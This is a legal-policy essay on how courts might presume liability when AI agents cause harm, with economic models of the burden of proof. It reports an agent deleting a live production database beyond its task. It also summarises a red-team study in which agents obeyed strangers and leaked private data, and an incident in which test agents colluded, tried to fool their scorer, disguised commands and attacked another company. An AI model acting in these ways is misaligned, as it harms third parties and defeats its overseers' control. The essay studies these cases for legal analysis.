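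Even a proven defect should not end the rental firm's claim, because it does not show that PocketOS was careful. If it did end the claim, the rental firm would have to work out which of several suppliers was responsible, although it chose none of them. It is fairer for PocketOS to pay and then pursue its suppliers. But suppliers often cap their liability by contract, so a small deployer may recover little. A deployer that could not have discovered the defect, and was otherwise careful, has a better defence under the remaining ground.

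### Whether PocketOS took reasonable care

In its favour, PocketOS used a leading model with written safety rules and set the agent to work in a test environment. Crane says he did not know the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had known.

Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that tokens limited to one project or environment did exist, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens he describes restrict only where they work, and only a separate system for outside apps is described as limiting what its user may do. If PocketOS needed the token for its live website's domains, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

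PocketOS's handling of backups is more damaging to its case. Crane himself quotes the warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A recent copy kept somewhere else would have protected the rental firms from a bad agent, a careless employee or a failed disk, and PocketOS could have kept one without predicting what Cursor might do. Because PocketOS has the burden of persuasion in this example, it would probably lose.

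Under Thayer's rule, by contrast, Crane's testimony about the model and the safety rules would probably remove the presumption. The rental firm would then have to prove carelessness, but Crane's own post would give it most of the evidence.

PocketOS would have a reasonable case for passing part of the cost on to Railway. Crane says he alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes, and more than 30 hours later it still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Since the eventual recovery was so quick, much of Saturday's disruption may have come from the delay in finding a backup that Railway already had.

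### What logs and permissions can prove

An action log can show what an agent did and in what order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a fuller record, called "decision–action lineage", which traces a decision from the original data through the model's inference to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. At PocketOS, such a record would contain the credential error, the file in which the agent found the token, the command it sent and Railway's response. It would also show whether the agent had seen anything that identified the volume as live.

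The deployer usually keeps the log and has a motive to alter it. Software can make tampering detectable by computing a short fingerprint of each entry from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing one entry then changes every later fingerprint. If an independent party holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, the deployer cannot alter earlier entries undetected. But the method cannot show that the log was complete or accurate when it was first written.

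Permission records show what an agent was able to do, which may be far more than its user wanted. The PocketOS token allowed the agent to delete any volume in the account, so a court that looked only at permissions would conclude that the company had authorised the agent to destroy its database. Records of permissions and instructions also need dates, since a deployer could tighten its settings after the harm and present them as the original ones.

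### Identifiers and signed payments

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests that links them to a deployer or supplier. Railway would have known from it that the deletion came from an agent. Anyone can copy a plain-text label, so a digital signature is safer. The sender signs with a secret key, and others check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the sender had the secret key, though the sender may have stolen it. It is good evidence for a presumption about who acted, but it doesn't show whether the deployer was careful.

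Payments have the most developed system of signed instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, records a user's consent in signed documents called mandates. A user who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate listing the goods and the price. Users can also sign an intent mandate in advance, which lets the agent buy while they are away if an offer meets conditions such as a maximum price. A payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved.

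A cart mandate is strong evidence against a user who denies agreeing to a price, because changing any figure makes the signature invalid. An intent mandate is good evidence of limits that a computer can check, such as a price or a date. It is much weaker evidence when the user has asked for "a good hotel" or a "convenient" flight. Neither mandate proves that the user read the terms or that the agent described the choice honestly before asking for a signature, so a manipulated agent could obtain a valid signature for the wrong goods.

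Mandates also cover only purchases. Andrew's agent cancelled a booking and PocketOS's agent deleted a volume, and neither act involved a payment. A similar system could require a signed approval for irreversible acts, but it would have worked in these cases only if the gym and Railway had refused requests without one.

### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as a written confession.

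An agent's own explanation for running a harmful command is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes the explanation afterwards, as it writes any other reply, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. It does not consult a record of the process that led to the command. An angry question about a disaster also tends to prompt an apology, whether or not the apology is accurate.

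Another reason for caution is that the agent confessed to breaking a safety rule that did not literally cover what it had done. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command. The agent reasonably argued that the deletion was far worse than the examples in the rule, but a lawyer for PocketOS who relied on the confession to prove disobedience could find that the written rules did not support the claim.

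Investigators can still use the explanation to decide what to check. The agent said that it had not read Railway's documentation before acting, and a log could confirm this. Andrew's agent reported that it had tried the cancellation on the first person in the queue, and the gym's records could confirm that. Reasoning that an agent wrote down before acting is better evidence than a later explanation, because nobody had yet asked it to account for itself, though models do not always write down everything that influenced them.

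### Missing logs and the developer's records

A deployer may have no log because it never kept one, the software deleted old entries, or someone destroyed the evidence. American federal courts treat these cases differently from one another. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses records that cannot be replaced, the judge may order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. But the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

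A deployer that never turned on logging will usually face no penalty under this rule, but it would have trouble rebutting a presumption of fault. The 2019 European proposal would go further and have courts presume whatever the missing log was needed to prove, which is reasonable for a business that switched logging off but harsh on a consumer whose software never offered it.

The developer's records are harder to get. The developer may have the requests that reached its model, the exact version of the model that answered them and the results of its safety tests. In an American lawsuit, the removed gym customer could subpoena these records from a developer that was not a party. The developer could object that they contained trade secrets or Andrew's private messages, and it might already have deleted them. Suing in small-claims court would cost less, but these courts generally allow little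 or no exchange of evidence.

Colorado's new *Senate Bill 26-189* gives some consumers part of the information they would need. It covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. If the decision goes against a consumer, the company that used the system must explain within 30 days what role the system played. The consumer can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. Developers and deployers must keep for at least three years the records needed to prove their compliance.

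A consumer could therefore learn whom to sue, which the gym customer could not easily do. But the law protects trade secrets, does not entitle the consumer to a full action log, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The law would not cover the gym waitlist or the PocketOS deletion, because neither involved such a decision.

Consumers who deploy agents also struggle to get evidence when they are the defendants. If Andrew could rebut a presumption only with Anthropic's test results, he would have no defence in practice. A statute should either require suppliers to give users a complete record of what their agents did or accept the records an ordinary user can reasonably keep.

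### Presumptions for companies that follow a standard

Some legislators have proposed the reverse, that courts presume a company was careful if it followed an approved standard. The certification provision in Senator Warner's S. 5051 works this way. Supporters can argue that such a presumption gives companies a clear target and a reason to let outsiders inspect their systems.

Colorado passed the best-known example, then repealed it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. Courts would have presumed that they had taken such care if they met the act's requirements, which included documentation for developers, and risk management and yearly impact assessments for deployers. The presumption would have applied only in suits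 by the attorney general, not in injured people's claims for compensation.

According to Morrison Foerster (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old act was due to take effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the duty of care, so a presumption of reasonable care would have nothing to apply to. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

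The replacement takes nearly the opposite approach. Compliance with it is not a defence under any other law. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed or agreed to. The Colorado General Assembly also voided any contract term between the two that shifts one party's liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other. There is an exception for developers whose systems are used in ways they did not intend, and the rest of the contract stands. A similar rule for agents would stop a powerful supplier from making a firm like PocketOS pay for the supplier's mistakes.

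In March 2025, California's SB 813 offered civil immunity to AI certified by a private body (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill instead offered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in civil claims (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). According to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation, the certificate had to be valid when the claimant was injured. The Appropriations Committee held the bill back later that month.

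The bill returned in 2026 in a different form. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed a version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed the commission and made clear that companies need not undergo audits. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that both houses passed the bill on 30 August. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework for independent assessments. The presumption comes from the 2025 version and may not be in the final text, so citing it as California law requires checking that text first.

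A presumption that a certified developer was careful would have changed less than its supporters and critics might expect. The claimant in an ordinary negligence claim must already prove carelessness, so the burden of persuasion would have stayed where it was. A certificate might still impress a jury. It would have the most effect alongside a presumption of fault, because it could return the burden to the victim.

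A certificate may also not cover the part of the system that caused the harm. An auditor could find Claude Opus 4.6 safe in testing without knowing that PocketOS had left a powerful token in an ordinary file, or that Railway would delete a live database on request. Any presumption of care should therefore apply only to the part of the system that the auditor examined, and only if the auditor examined the version in use when the harm occurred.

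### Dividing the blame between user and developer

Once the victim has been paid, the companies may still disagree about their shares. *Operational Agency*, an article by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, proposes a method for tracing an agent's conduct back to the people who shaped it. A court would examine three features of the system, each standing in for something that the law usually looks for in a person:

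- its pursuit of goals, in place of intent;
- its ability to predict outcomes, in place of foresight;
- its safety design, in place of a standard of care.

The court would then draw a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide responsibility. In the article's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and none of the agents can be sued. The court would use the graph to trace the copying back through the agents to the user's request and the developer's design, and ask what each person had contributed. The proposal does not make the AI system a legal person.

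In the PocketOS case, the graph would include PocketOS's choice of task, rules, token and backups, as well as Cursor's guardrails, Anthropic's model and Railway's deletion system. The agent was trying to fix a credential error, so its goal doesn't suggest that anyone wanted the data destroyed. To assess foresight, the court could ask whether the agent was able to check which environment the volume belonged to, and whether Cursor's or Anthropic's tests had shown that it often failed to check. The safety design implicates several companies, because a confirmation step at Cursor or Railway, or a separate backup at PocketOS, could have prevented most of the harm.

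The method organises the evidence well, but a court would still have to decide how much each omission mattered. Treating an agent's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent could also mislead the court. An agent may persistently pursue a harmful intermediate step that neither its user nor its developer wanted, and the court should not attribute that persistence to either of them.

Mukherjee and Chang's earlier paper, *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), suggests a further limit. It argues that a user and an agent can influence each other so much over a long task that nobody can separate their contributions, and suggests that the law may then have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent. The PocketOS case is easier because each company made a distinct choice that a court can examine. In a month-long project with thousands of exchanges, the graph might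 be inconclusive, and the burden of proof would then decide the case.

*Operational Agency* offers a way to weigh evidence, but not a rule for who must produce it. A court could combine it with a presumption by first ordering PocketOS to compensate the rental firm, then using the graph to decide how much Cursor, Anthropic and Railway owe PocketOS, within the limits of their contracts.

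## Agents that act for many users

A red-light camera law can presume that the registered owner is responsible because a car usually has one registered owner and can have only one driver at a time. The presumptions discussed so far similarly assume that each AI agent's account belongs to one deployer who gives the instructions. Many agents do not fit this pattern. Twenty colleagues may share one agent, or a company may run the same agent inside thousands of customers' accounts. Agents belonging to different people may together harm one victim, and some agents start other agents without notifying anyone.

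### When several people instruct one agent

Suppose an accounting firm puts an agent in a group chat with two clients, a café and a florist. The café's manager asks the agent to clear out old invoices, and it deletes the florist's invoices too. A presumption of liability could apply to the firm, which set up the agent, or to the café, which gave the instruction.

Courts face a similar choice when one employer lends a worker to another and the worker injures someone. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), Liverpool's harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm loading a ship. The driver carelessly injured a man on the quay. The hire contract said the driver was the firm's servant, but the House of Lords still held the harbour authority liable. The firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, and the judges placed a heavy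 burden on any employer that claims to have passed responsibility to a borrower.

The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Standard Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1909). Standard Oil supplied a winch and its operator to a contractor loading a ship, and the contractor's men signalled when to hoist. The Court regarded the signals as information the operator needed for his job, so it held that he remained Standard Oil's employee.

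The lent-employee doctrine therefore already works much like a rebuttable presumption against the lender. In the invoice case, the accounting firm would be presumed liable because, although the café chose the task, the firm decided which files the agent could delete and whether it had to check with the client who owned them. The firm could rebut the presumption by showing that it had handed over this control, for example by giving the café its own copy of the agent and letting the café set the permissions.

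Sometimes two parties share control. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a worker fitting air conditioning in an English factory crawled through some ducting, broke a sprinkler pipe and flooded the building. His employer had hired him out to another firm, and both firms had someone on site supervising him. The Court of Appeal held both firms liable and split the cost equally. A court could do the same with an agent that two companies manage together, and the victim would not have to guess which one was in charge.

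The doctrine assumes that workers know whose orders to follow. A crane driver would ignore a passer-by who told him to move a crate, but an agent might obey. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by running six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, the software Andrew used. Each agent had its own virtual machine, access to email and a chat server, and an owner who had set it up and could change its permissions. Anyone else who wrote to it was a "non-owner". Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

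The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful, even when the request did not benefit the owner. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and another disclosed bank and medical details that the researchers had planted in its owner's mail. The agents did refuse some requests that looked suspicious. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses in an early version of the software and did not try to measure how often agents fail, so a court can't use their results to estimate how likely an agent is to obey a stranger.

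They do suggest that an owner should not escape liability just by proving that someone else gave the instruction. Otherwise an owner who left an agent open to strangers would be better off than one who had restricted access. The owner should have to show that the stranger got past sensible restrictions, as an account holder would after a login theft. An owner who can identify the stranger can try to recover the money from them.

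Proving who gave the instruction can also be hard. The study found that people could impersonate an agent's owner, so an order under the owner's name may have come from someone else. OpenClaw agents can also rewrite their own memory and operating instructions during a conversation. A remark by the café's manager on Monday could therefore affect what the agent does for the florist on Thursday, and the cause would not appear in a log of Thursday's conversation.

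The study leaves open who is responsible when an agent discloses private data: the person who asked for the data or the person who built the agent without enough safeguards. For an injured outsider, the owner is the better first defendant because the outsider can find the owner, who also holds the records. The presumption does not help an owner who is the victim. One agent in the study disabled its owner's email setup at a non-owner's request, and the owner would have had to prove a claim against the non-owner in the ordinary way.

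### When one company's agent works in many accounts

A company that runs an agent for thousands of customers may argue that each customer is responsible for what the agent does in that customer's account. The leading American case on this argument is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerns hacking law rather than compensation for an injury.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates directly with Amazon.

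Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon's terms also require agents to identify themselves, and Perplexity declined to have Comet do so. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and its California counterpart.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems while the case is pending. She also ordered Perplexity to delete the customer data the agents had collected there. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she found a customer's permission did not amount to authorisation from Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which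 the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after being told to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it access. The appeals court paused her order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the person who accessed Amazon's computers was the user. The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had focused on authorisation and had assumed, with little analysis, that the company itself had accessed Facebook.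 They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI tool.

According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case has gone back to the trial court, and so far the appeals court has decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims.

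The judges decided that Perplexity had not accessed the site, so they did not need to decide whether it had authorisation. The ruling therefore does not mean that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. The judges also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's actions, so the ruling does not prevent a legislature or court from holding an agent company liable for harm.

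If lawmakers applied the court's reasoning to compensation claims, they would put customers at risk of liability. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the decision affects Perplexity's users, since a footnote confirms that Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service. Under such a rule, a customer who asked an assistant only to find cheap batteries could be the main defendant for any harm it caused during the search.

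Who is liable could also depend on where the agent runs, which matters little to a victim. Ropes & Gray point out that when an agent contacts a website from its supplier's servers, this might count as the supplier's own access. Suppose two companies' agents make the same mistake and cancel a stranger's booking, one running in the customer's browser and the other on the company's servers. Both companies decided how their agents choose what to click, so where the agent runs is a poor reason to make the customer pay in one case and the company in the other.

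Whether the harm happened in one account or in many is a better guide to who should be presumed responsible. If one customer's agent cancels a stranger's booking, the customer's instructions may well explain it, so it is sensible to presume that the customer or another deployer is responsible. If agents do the same thing in hundreds of unrelated accounts, that suggests a common cause.

Suppose an agent company has 100,000 customers, and in an ordinary week the agents in seven accounts cancel a stranger's booking. One week the number rises to 700. If the customers have not changed how they use the agent, their behaviour explains about seven of these cases, and something the accounts share explains the other 99%. The shared cause might be a faulty update, or planted text on a website that many of the agents read. A presumption against the company would then have a factual basis, which constitutional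 law may require. The company could rebut it by showing that the problem came from something outside its control that sensible precautions would not have stopped.

### When many agents combine on one victim

One company, OpenAI, was running the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 that went on to take part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

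It would be very hard to tell which agent caused which part of the damage, because the agents shared results and some ran experiments that helped the others but risked failing their own tasks. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. But OpenAI had launched all the agents, so Hugging Face would know whom to sue without dividing the damage among them.

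In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and blames the company's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit does not depend on what any single agent did. Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

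California claims public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares) and unfair competition. It seeks penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices, neither of which would compensate Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In that reply, OpenAI addresses whether it was unusually careless but does not dispute whose agents they were.

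Attribution would have been much harder if the 700 agents had belonged to 700 different people. Tort law has several rules for cases with many wrongdoers or with wrongdoers the victim cannot tell apart.

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then recover the others' shares from them. Courts traditionally apply it when people act together, or when their separate wrongs cause an indivisible harm. If two careless drivers collide and crash into a shop, causing $50,000 of damage, the shopkeeper can collect the full amount from either driver. If the other driver is bankrupt, the one who paid bears the whole loss. Many American states now restrict this rule and make defendants pay only their own shares in some or all cases.

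In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and since neither could, both were liable for all of it.

The rule in *Summers* shifts the burden on causation only after the victim has proved that every defendant was careless. Suppose one of 700 agents deleted a company's database, and the records do not show which. If a statute also presumed that all 700 account holders had been careless, courts could use *Summers* to hold each of them liable for the entire loss, even though each would have only a one in 700 chance of having caused it, compared with roughly one in two for each hunter in *Summers*. Legislators who enact such a presumption should therefore specify whether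 courts may combine it with *Summers*.

The same court took a different approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell said she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, but she did not know which company had made the pills. As many as 200 companies had sold the drug. The court thought it would be unfair to apply the *Summers* rule, because the real manufacturer might not be among the defendants. It let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market, and made each liable for a share of the loss equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. A company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million loss.

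For agents, a court could measure shares by the number of harmful requests from each account. But market share worked for DES because every company sold the same drug, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it created. Agents in a joint attack may do very different things. One might find the security flaw with a single request while another sends 10,000 requests that achieve nothing.

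### Seven hundred defendants or one

Suppose agents working through 700 accounts flood a ticket seller's website and cause a loss of $1.4 million, or $2,000 per account holder if divided equally. If finding and suing each account holder costs $5,000, the seller would spend $3.5 million to recover at most $1.4 million. It would therefore not sue, even if a presumption guaranteed that it would win every case.

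The table compares the possible rules. The last row assumes that all 700 customers use an agent that one company runs.

| Rule | Who pays the ticket seller | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Each account holder, $2,000 | Suing costs more than it recovers |
| Joint and several liability | Any account holder, up to $1.4 million | Few can pay that much, and whoever does must pursue 699 others |
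| Shares based on requests | Each account holder, in proportion | Requests may not reflect responsibility, and most shares are too small to sue for |
| Presumption against the company that runs the agent | The company, $1.4 million | The company may pay for its customers' misuse |

With a presumption against the company, one lawsuit could replace 700. The ticket seller would have to prove that the company's agent sent the harmful requests through many accounts, and the court would then presume the company liable. The company would keep the right to recover from customers who were at fault, which would be cheaper for it than for the ticket seller because it already has their names, payment details and contracts.

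Suppose its records show that 35 customers told the agent to overload the website, while the other 665 only asked it to find tickets. If the 35 caused the whole loss, the company could claim $40,000 from each of them. If they added to a problem the agent's design had caused, and owed only their equal shares, the company would recover $70,000. The remaining $1.33 million, spread over its 100,000 customers, would come to $13.30 each.

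The company can object that it is being held liable for its customers' choices. Defenders of Perplexity made a related point about hacking law. EFF, a digital rights group, agreed with the Ninth Circuit that users, not Perplexity, operate the assistant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* warns against using computer crime laws to punish "tools that automate a user's access to their own information". The judges thought banning Comet from Amazon "would impair consumer choice". Congress accepted a similar argument from car rental companies when it passed the Graves Amendment.

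This objection is strong when the customer deliberately caused the harm and the company had reasonable safeguards. Nobody expects the maker of an ordinary browser to pay when a customer uses it for fraud. The objection is weaker for the 665 customers who asked for tickets, because the company decided how the agent would search for the tickets. Comet's assistant also needs Perplexity's servers for each navigation instruction, so Perplexity has a chance to notice and stop a harmful pattern.

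A legislature could partly answer the objection by letting the company rebut the presumption if it proves that customers deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards, identifies them and gives the victim the evidence. Florida similarly requires a car owner to name the driver. The ticket seller would then have 35 known defendants who might each owe $40,000, which would usually be worth suing for. The seller would also bear the risk that some of them could not pay.

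The presumption should not apply to a project that publishes agent software for people to run on their own machines. The project may have no record of the requests and no way to stop them. If all 700 account holders had run OpenClaw on their own computers, the ticket seller might have no common deployer to sue and would have to rely on the other three rules.

### When agents start other agents

Suppose a shop owner asks her agent to reduce her electricity bill. It starts three more agents to compare suppliers, and one of them hires a negotiating agent from another company. The negotiating agent lies to a supplier, which loses money. The shop owner did not know the negotiating agent existed.

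Under existing law, a human agent with authority to delegate can appoint a subagent, who then acts for both the agent and the original principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the appointing agent is software, it cannot bear that responsibility, so the responsibility has to pass to a person or company further up the chain of delegation.

The most workable rule would presume the shop owner liable for agents that her own agent started under her accounts, and the other company liable for the negotiating agent it runs. She should not be able to rebut the presumption by saying she didn't know about the extra agents, since deployers use agents so that they don't have to follow every step. She also should not be able to rebut it by showing that the software ignored her limit on starting new agents, just as she could not if it had ignored any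 other instruction.

An agent may also take on work from another person's agent that did not start it. At Hugging Face, OpenAI had launched all the agents separately, and they gave one another tasks through the message board. METR traced assignments back to one coordinating agent in nine of 30 randomly chosen agent runs. If those agents had belonged to different people, each of the other deployers could have blamed the coordinator's deployer. The rule for strangers' instructions would work here too. The deployer whose agent did the harm would pay first and then try to recover the money from the coordinator's deployer.

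Both rules depend on records of who started or instructed each agent. An agent's identifier would need to name the agent that started it, and a single missing link in the chain of records can defeat the claim. If each link has a 95% chance of being reliably recorded, a chain of four links is complete about 81% of the time and a chain of ten about 60%.

The agents may also alter the evidence. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, though always on a small scale. A court should therefore give more weight to records that agents cannot change, such as those of the company providing the computing power.

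Payment records can help when an agent cannot otherwise be traced to a person. Someone has to pay for the computing power used to start an agent, so a court could presume that the agent was working for the person whose account paid its bills. That person could rebut the presumption by proving that someone had stolen the account. The rule would not help if the agent paid with funds that nobody can link to a person.

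## Effects on care, claims and insurance

A presumption determines who pays after an AI agent causes harm, but it may also change how deployers behave beforehand if they know about it. Economists have modelled this effect for ordinary accidents, and a simple version of their models works for AI agents too. Its figures help show how a presumption could affect small businesses and insurance premiums.

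### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution, such as keeping a separate backup, costs a deployer B a year. L is the victim's loss if something goes wrong. The yearly chance of harm is p₀ without the precaution and p₁ with it. If harm occurs, q is the chance that a careless deployer has to pay and r is the chance that a careful one does. A deployer who wants to keep its costs down takes the precaution when

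B + p₁·r·L < p₀·q·L

The left side is the cost of being careful, including damages that a court may award even if the deployer was careful. The right side is the damages a careless deployer can expect to pay.

Suppose B is $2,000, L is $100,000, p₀ is 0.06 and p₁ is 0.01. The precaution prevents an average of $5,000 of harm a year, so it is well worth its cost. But suppose also that r is 0.1 and that q is only 0.3 because victims struggle to prove carelessness. Care then costs the deployer $2,000 + (0.01 × 0.1 × $100,000) = $2,100, while carelessness costs 0.06 × 0.3 × $100,000 = $1,800, so the deployer doesn't take the precaution.

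Now suppose a presumption raises q to 0.8 and r to 0.3. Taking the precaution then costs the deployer $2,300 and skipping it costs $4,800, so the deployer takes it. Strict liability, under which q and r are both 1, also leads the deployer to take the precaution.

| Rule and deployer | Cost with the precaution | Cost without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | $2,100 | $1,800 | Does nothing |
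| Presumption | $2,300 | $4,800 | Takes the precaution |
| Strict liability | $3,000 | $6,000 | Takes the precaution |
| Presumption, user with $20,000 | $2,060 | $960 | Does nothing |
| Strict liability, user with $20,000 | $2,200 | $1,200 | Does nothing |

The last two rows concern a user who is largely judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award. Someone with only $20,000 cannot lose more than that, so $20,000 replaces L in the formula, and even certain liability costs the user less than the precaution. With these figures, the presumption changes a user's choice only if that user has more than about $44,400 to lose.

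A weak presumption might not change anyone's choice. If r stays at 0.1, the precaution is worth taking only if q exceeds 0.35. A Thayer presumption, which disappears once the deployer testifies that it was careful, might not raise q that far.

In the model, the deployer knows these probabilities, cares only about money and treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000. Only the deployer can prevent the harm there, damages equal the loss and lawsuits cost nothing. All the figures are invented, and nobody has measured q or r for AI agents.

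### Who can prove care more cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which party should bear the burden of proof if the aim is to keep litigation costs down. In their model, both parties know what the evidence would show, and the party with the burden presents it only if it is favourable. The claimant should therefore bear the burden if the probability that the defendant was careless, multiplied by the claimant's cost of proving it, is less than the probability that the defendant was careful, multiplied by the defendant's cost of proving that.

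Suppose 30% of deployers whose agents cause harm were careless. A victim would spend $6,000 on subpoenas and an expert, while the deployer could produce its log and settings for $1,000. Putting the burden on victims costs an average of 0.3 × $6,000 = $1,800 per case, and putting it on deployers costs 0.7 × $1,000 = $700. The deployer should bear the burden here, even though most deployers were careful. At this rate of carelessness, the same holds whenever the victim's costs are more than about 2.3 times the deployer's.

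Hay and Spier use the same reasoning to explain why some courts presume that a person driving someone else's car is acting for the owner. The owner can more easily show what the arrangement was. This reasoning doesn't support a presumption against a consumer whose AI agent keeps no records, because that consumer may find it as hard as the victim does to prove what happened.

In Hay and Spier's basic model, moving the burden of proof does not change how careful people are. Both sides have access to conclusive evidence, so careless defendants always pay (q = 1 in the formula) and careful ones never do (r = 0), whoever bears the burden. The deployer takes the precaution either way. They do not claim that this holds in practice.

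The result changes once evidence can be missing, as Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022) show in *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?* As proof becomes harder, a negligence rule comes closer to no liability if victims bear the burden of proof, and closer to strict liability if injurers bear it. The gym customer who was removed knew only the name on an account, and so was almost in the position of a victim with no claim.

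A presumption therefore encourages care as long as p₀ times the rise in q is greater than p₁ times the rise in r. In the worked example, these products are 0.03 and 0.002, so the condition is easily met. Guerra and colleagues add that false evidence could reverse the effect. If careless deployers could edit their logs or produce safety policies they had never followed, q might be only 0.35 even with a presumption. Carelessness would then cost $2,100 and care $2,300, so the deployer would again do nothing. A presumption works best alongside records that the deployer cannot secretly alter.

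Not all economists agree that the burden of proof should fall on the person whose conduct is in question. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) finds that when one party's conduct is in dispute, putting the burden on the other party influences that conduct most. A burden on deployers could discourage care partly because careful deployers would have to pay to prove they were careful, which would make care less rewarding.

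Gómez (2001), in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, works out when the cost of proving care matters, assuming that courts award damages only for the additional harm that carelessness causes. In the worked example, with perfect evidence, the deployer compares $5,000 in expected damages with $2,000 plus 1% of the cost of proof, because a careful deployer must prove its care only in the 1% of years when harm occurs. Proof would have to cost $300,000 to change its decision. But if harm were common even with good care, deployers would often have to prove their care, and the cost could outweigh the benefit of being careful.

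### Weak claims and small deployers

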